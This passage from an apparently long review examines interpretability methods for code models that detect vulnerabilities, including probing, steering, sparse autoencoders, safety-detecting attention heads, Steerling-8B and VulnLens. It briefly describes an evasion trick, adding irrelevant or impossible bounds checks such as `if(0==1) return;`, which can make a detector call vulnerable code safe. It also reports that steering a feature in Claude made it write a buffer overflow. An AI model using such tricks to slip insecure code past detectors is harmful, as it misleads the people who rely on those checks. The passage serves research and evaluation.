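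CoCoA can separate two uses of `<`, but it probably provides no information about `if`. The main analysis discarded every token that occurred more than 15,000 times, to keep common tokens from dominating the clusters, and `if` very likely occurs more often than that in 30,000 programs. With `if` included, one could check whether its vectors in versions A, B and E fall into different clusters. A label such as "control flow" for all three would show only that an `if` is present.

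### Concepts that are present but perhaps unused

Researchers who already have a concept in mind can look for it directly in a model's activations. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of vulnerable and fixed C functions in eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for the vulnerable versions, subtracted the average for the fixed ones, and used the difference as a direction for vulnerability. In 87% to 88% of new pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than its fix. But a simple classifier that judged single functions from their activations reached an AUC of at most about 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5.

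This beats the 78% that Cichoń and Dmitruk's classifiers reached on pairs, but the same doubt applies to both results. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may partly capture how code changes in any edit. A direction learned from buffer overflows also correctly ordered most pairs with unrelated flaws. That could be because it represents risk in general, or because it captures a general difference between code before and after a fix. In one dataset, the vulnerable versions were 20% longer on average. Melo and colleagues report length-controlled figures only for single functions, so it's unclear how much length contributes to the result on pairs.

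Even a clean direction shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) tests the two separately. Simple classifiers distinguished safe from vulnerable code using a model's layers, with 71% to 87% accuracy depending on the type of weakness. The researchers then disabled attention heads and observed the effect on the model's output to find out which parts cause it to write insecure code.

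Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, is another way to test whether the model uses a concept. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) computed a security direction from pairs of secure and insecure programs and found that adding it made models write more secure code. They also report that models are often "aware" of a flaw while writing it, meaning that the activations point in the insecure direction. This is evidence that the activations differ, but not that the model could have used the difference to avoid the flaw.

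Wendlinger and colleagues warn that the two programs in a pair should differ only in the chosen concept. If the insecure examples lack a check, as version C does, the direction may represent the presence of an `if`. Pairs like A and E, which differ only in `not`, would isolate the condition much better. Testing the direction on version D could then show whether it also works without an `if`.

### Sparse autoencoders

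A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. The usual motivation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

a = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

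JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to 0. Each entry of a is a feature, and the matching row of W_dec is its direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in a)

so the network has to reconstruct x accurately while using few features at a time. Researchers then have to work out what each feature means, usually from the inputs that activate it.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model that wrote solutions to short Python problems. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any code, and looked for features that differed between problems it later solved and problems it failed. The best error feature predicted failures with an F1 score of 0.821, which they call reliable.

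The model failed about 70% of the problems, though, so predicting failure every time would give an F1 score of 0.824. After further training, the model failed 62%, and the feature's score of 0.772 was barely above the 0.762 from always predicting failure. Their AUC of about 0.6 is a better guide and indicates a weak signal. They also conclude that the model represents errors better than correctness, because the best feature for correct programs scored only 0.504, but most of that gap is due to correct programs being rarer.

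The interventions are more informative. Tahimic and Cheng steered the model by adding a feature associated with correct programs to its activations. This fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs, including one that had returned a count of zero for every character in a string, but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the model's 30% success rate, that is about 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 problems, so steering every answer would break more programs than it fixed.

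They then edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along this feature's direction. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature unrelated to correctness. The model often produced only comments or an empty string. So the direction matters for writing code at all, but the result doesn't show that it represents correctness. The tokens it promotes most are spaces, tabs and comments. A fairer control would be another feature that is equally active when the model starts to write code.

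Controls matter because a large edit can damage a model regardless of which neurons it changes. In an experiment from *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), disabling 27,086 selected neurons reduced a model's success at writing code to zero in all five programming languages. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons also reduced it, by 49% to 69%.

The strength of an edit also affects how much it can show about a model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on security vulnerabilities and on pictures of people bypassing security measures. When the researchers fixed this feature at five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a buffer overflow, which it otherwise did not. This shows that the feature can influence the code. It shows little about what the feature does when the model writes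 ordinary programs, because an activation that strong never occurs in normal use and is as unfamiliar to the model as a program with pieces cut out.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites research in which autoencoders trained from different random starting values learned different dictionaries of features, and random dictionaries did as well as trained ones on some tests of prediction and editing.

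None of these experiments separates an `if` from its condition. To do so, a researcher could look for a feature that is active for versions A and D but not for B and E. The researcher could then remove that feature at its normal strength. If a detector's verdict on A and D changed to "unsafe" while its verdicts on unrelated safe programs stayed the same, the detector would be relying on something close to a working check.

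### Heads that seem to detect safety checks

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, come closest to finding an internal concept like "bounds check present". They traced how Gemma-2-2b classified 472 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable, and concluded that certain attention heads are safety detectors, which respond to safe patterns such as boundary checks. On this account, the model outputs "vulnerable" when these heads detect none.

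The main evidence is that the most important heads concentrate their attention more sharply in safe functions than in vulnerable ones. Function length could produce the same pattern, because the test functions come from PrimeVul, where vulnerable functions tend to be longer, and a head that spreads its attention over more tokens will usually have smaller maximum weights. Al Atiiq and colleagues balanced the number of safe and vulnerable functions but don't describe matching their lengths.

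One of their interventions also counts against the explanation. If the model answers "vulnerable" when it finds no safe pattern, disabling a safety detector should make it give that answer more often. But when they disabled one of their top five heads and tested the model on functions it had classified correctly, it became less likely to answer "vulnerable". The share of vulnerable functions it recognised fell from 100% to 61.5%, while it still recognised 95.1% of the safe ones.

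If these heads do respond to checks, they may respond whether or not the checks make the code safe. Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add irrelevant boundary checks to vulnerable code to activate the heads and make the model answer "safe". They did not try this, but Das and colleagues' impossible condition, `if(0==1) return;`, had a similar effect on DeepWukong. Measuring how the heads respond to versions A, B and E would test this directly.

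### A model with concepts built in

In August 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argued that the problem starts in training. Ordinary training rewards a model for correct predictions, but not for activations that divide into meaningful parts. The paper's alternative is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs with the explanation built into its computation.

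Between the transformer and the final layer, which scores the possible output tokens, Steerling-8B has a concept module. The score of a token y, before its conversion to a probability, is then an exact sum:

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose `return` has a score of 4.0, of which 2.0 comes from "input validation", 1.5 from "web programming" and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing "input validation" at this point lowers the score to exactly 2.0. The explanation therefore predicts the effects of edits, as the paper requires, at least for edits to the concepts.

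The sum is exact only for the last step. It doesn't show how the transformer got from the prompt to "input validation", and the paper states that it does not make the whole model understandable. To measure the input's influence, the paper still replaces each token with a mask the model saw in training and records how much the score changes. The model can also retrieve training examples similar to its output, which resembles what one student in the code-generation study asked for. But the paper claims only that the model represents these examples similarly, not that they caused the output.

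The concepts need labels for training. A system called Atlas extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens of text and code, one passage at a time. Much of the method's value therefore depends on the labels. The paper gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes information about gender. Its contribution to a prediction would be numerically correct, but its name would mislead the reader.

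The same could happen with `if`. Versions A, B and E would probably all count as passages about input validation, so these labels wouldn't train the model to distinguish a working check from a useless one. An "input validation" concept could track only the presence of an `if`. The explanation would then perfectly predict the effect of removing the concept, but the concept's name would overstate the model's understanding. The paper's experiments don't include minimal pairs of this kind.

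### What the built-in explanations cost

The concept module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power and reports a small penalty that stayed the same as models scaled up. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unexplained remainder.

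On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This gap doesn't show how much the explanations reduce performance, because the models also differ in training data, computing power and design. The comparison with and without the module is better evidence of that. The claim that the module would make up less than 1% of the parameters in the largest models is a projection.

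The paper also argues that even a faithful post-hoc explanation depends on which model happens to come out of training. Suppose every vulnerable function in a dataset calls `strcpy` and has a buffer of size 64, and no safe function has either. One detector may learn to look for `strcpy` and another for `64`. Both are always right on this dataset, but a faithful explanation would mark `strcpy` for the first and `64` for the second. Nobody could tell from the detectors' accuracy which token an explanation would mark, and retraining a detector might change its explanation.

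This disagreement is useful to an auditor because the two detectors rely on different things and will fail on different programs. It is a problem for anyone who treats one model's explanation as a fact about vulnerabilities, or who assumes that the explanation will still hold after the next update. To address this, the paper gives every trained model the same list of concepts, the same way of representing a concept's absence, and the same way of summing the concepts' contributions. This makes explanations of different models easier to compare, although the contributions can still differ.

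### VulnLens: explanations as input

*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) introduces VulnLens, which gives a detector written explanations along with the code. GPT-5.4 first describes each function from seven angles, including memory access, control flow and the lifetime of objects. It doesn't receive the correct label, and its instructions forbid words such as "safe" or "vulnerable". A smaller language model with fixed weights converts the code and the descriptions into vectors. Trained attention layers then add information from each description to the code vectors, and a classifier predicts whether the function is vulnerable.

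In one example, a function from the emulator QEMU reads `edid_blob[s->reg]` without checking that `s->reg` is within range. When GPT-5.4 classified the code directly, it labelled the function not vulnerable. But it wrote in its description of memory access that no visible check limits `s->reg`, and VulnLens correctly labelled the function vulnerable.

Trad and colleagues trained VulnLens on 1,000 functions and tested it on 526 others. They compared it with a detector trained on code alone, VulnLens tested without descriptions, and a version trained on functions that were each paired with another function's descriptions.

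| Configuration | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VulnLens | 75.5% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
| Trained on code only | 67.9% | 66.4% | 73.7% | 69.9% |
| Descriptions withheld in testing | 71.3% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 67.1% |
| Descriptions shuffled in training | 62.0% | 59.8% | 75.6% | 66.8% |

When Trad and colleagues withheld the descriptions from the detector, its F1 score fell from 77.2% to 67.1%. The detector and the code were the same, so its verdicts must depend on the descriptions. But the detector had always received descriptions in training, so code without them was an unfamiliar input. They therefore say the drop measures how much the detector depends on the descriptions, not how much the descriptions improve detection. To measure that improvement, they compare full VulnLens with a detector trained on code alone, which scored 7.3 points lower.

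The other columns support this caution. Without descriptions, the detector became more precise but missed far more flaws, because it flagged only about 193 functions instead of 301. It was still more accurate than the detector trained on code alone. Much of the fall in F1 may therefore come from the detector answering "not vulnerable" more often, rather than from the loss of specific facts.

The descriptions explain the code rather than the verdict, so a developer can read all seven without learning which of them, if any, decided the answer. Two reviewers rated 97.6% and 99.5% of a sample of 210 descriptions as fully correct. With a weaker model, those ratings fell to 58% and 66%, yet the detector's F1 score fell by only 0.8 points. Trad and colleagues suggest that partly wrong descriptions still mention the relevant operations. If so, the detector may depend more on which operations a description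 mentions than on whether it describes them correctly.

For the upload function, a sentence can state the condition and its effect, which a score on `if` cannot. An accurate description of version B would say that the function logs a warning for a bad file and then saves it. But the detector might respond only to the mention of a check, just as the keyword detector responds to the `if`. To test this, one could leave the QEMU function unchanged and replace "no visible check constrains `s->reg`" with "a check tests `s->reg` but the read happens either way". The input would still look familiar, and the function would still be vulnerable. If the verdict changed to "not vulnerable", the detector would be relying on the mention of a check rather than what the check does.
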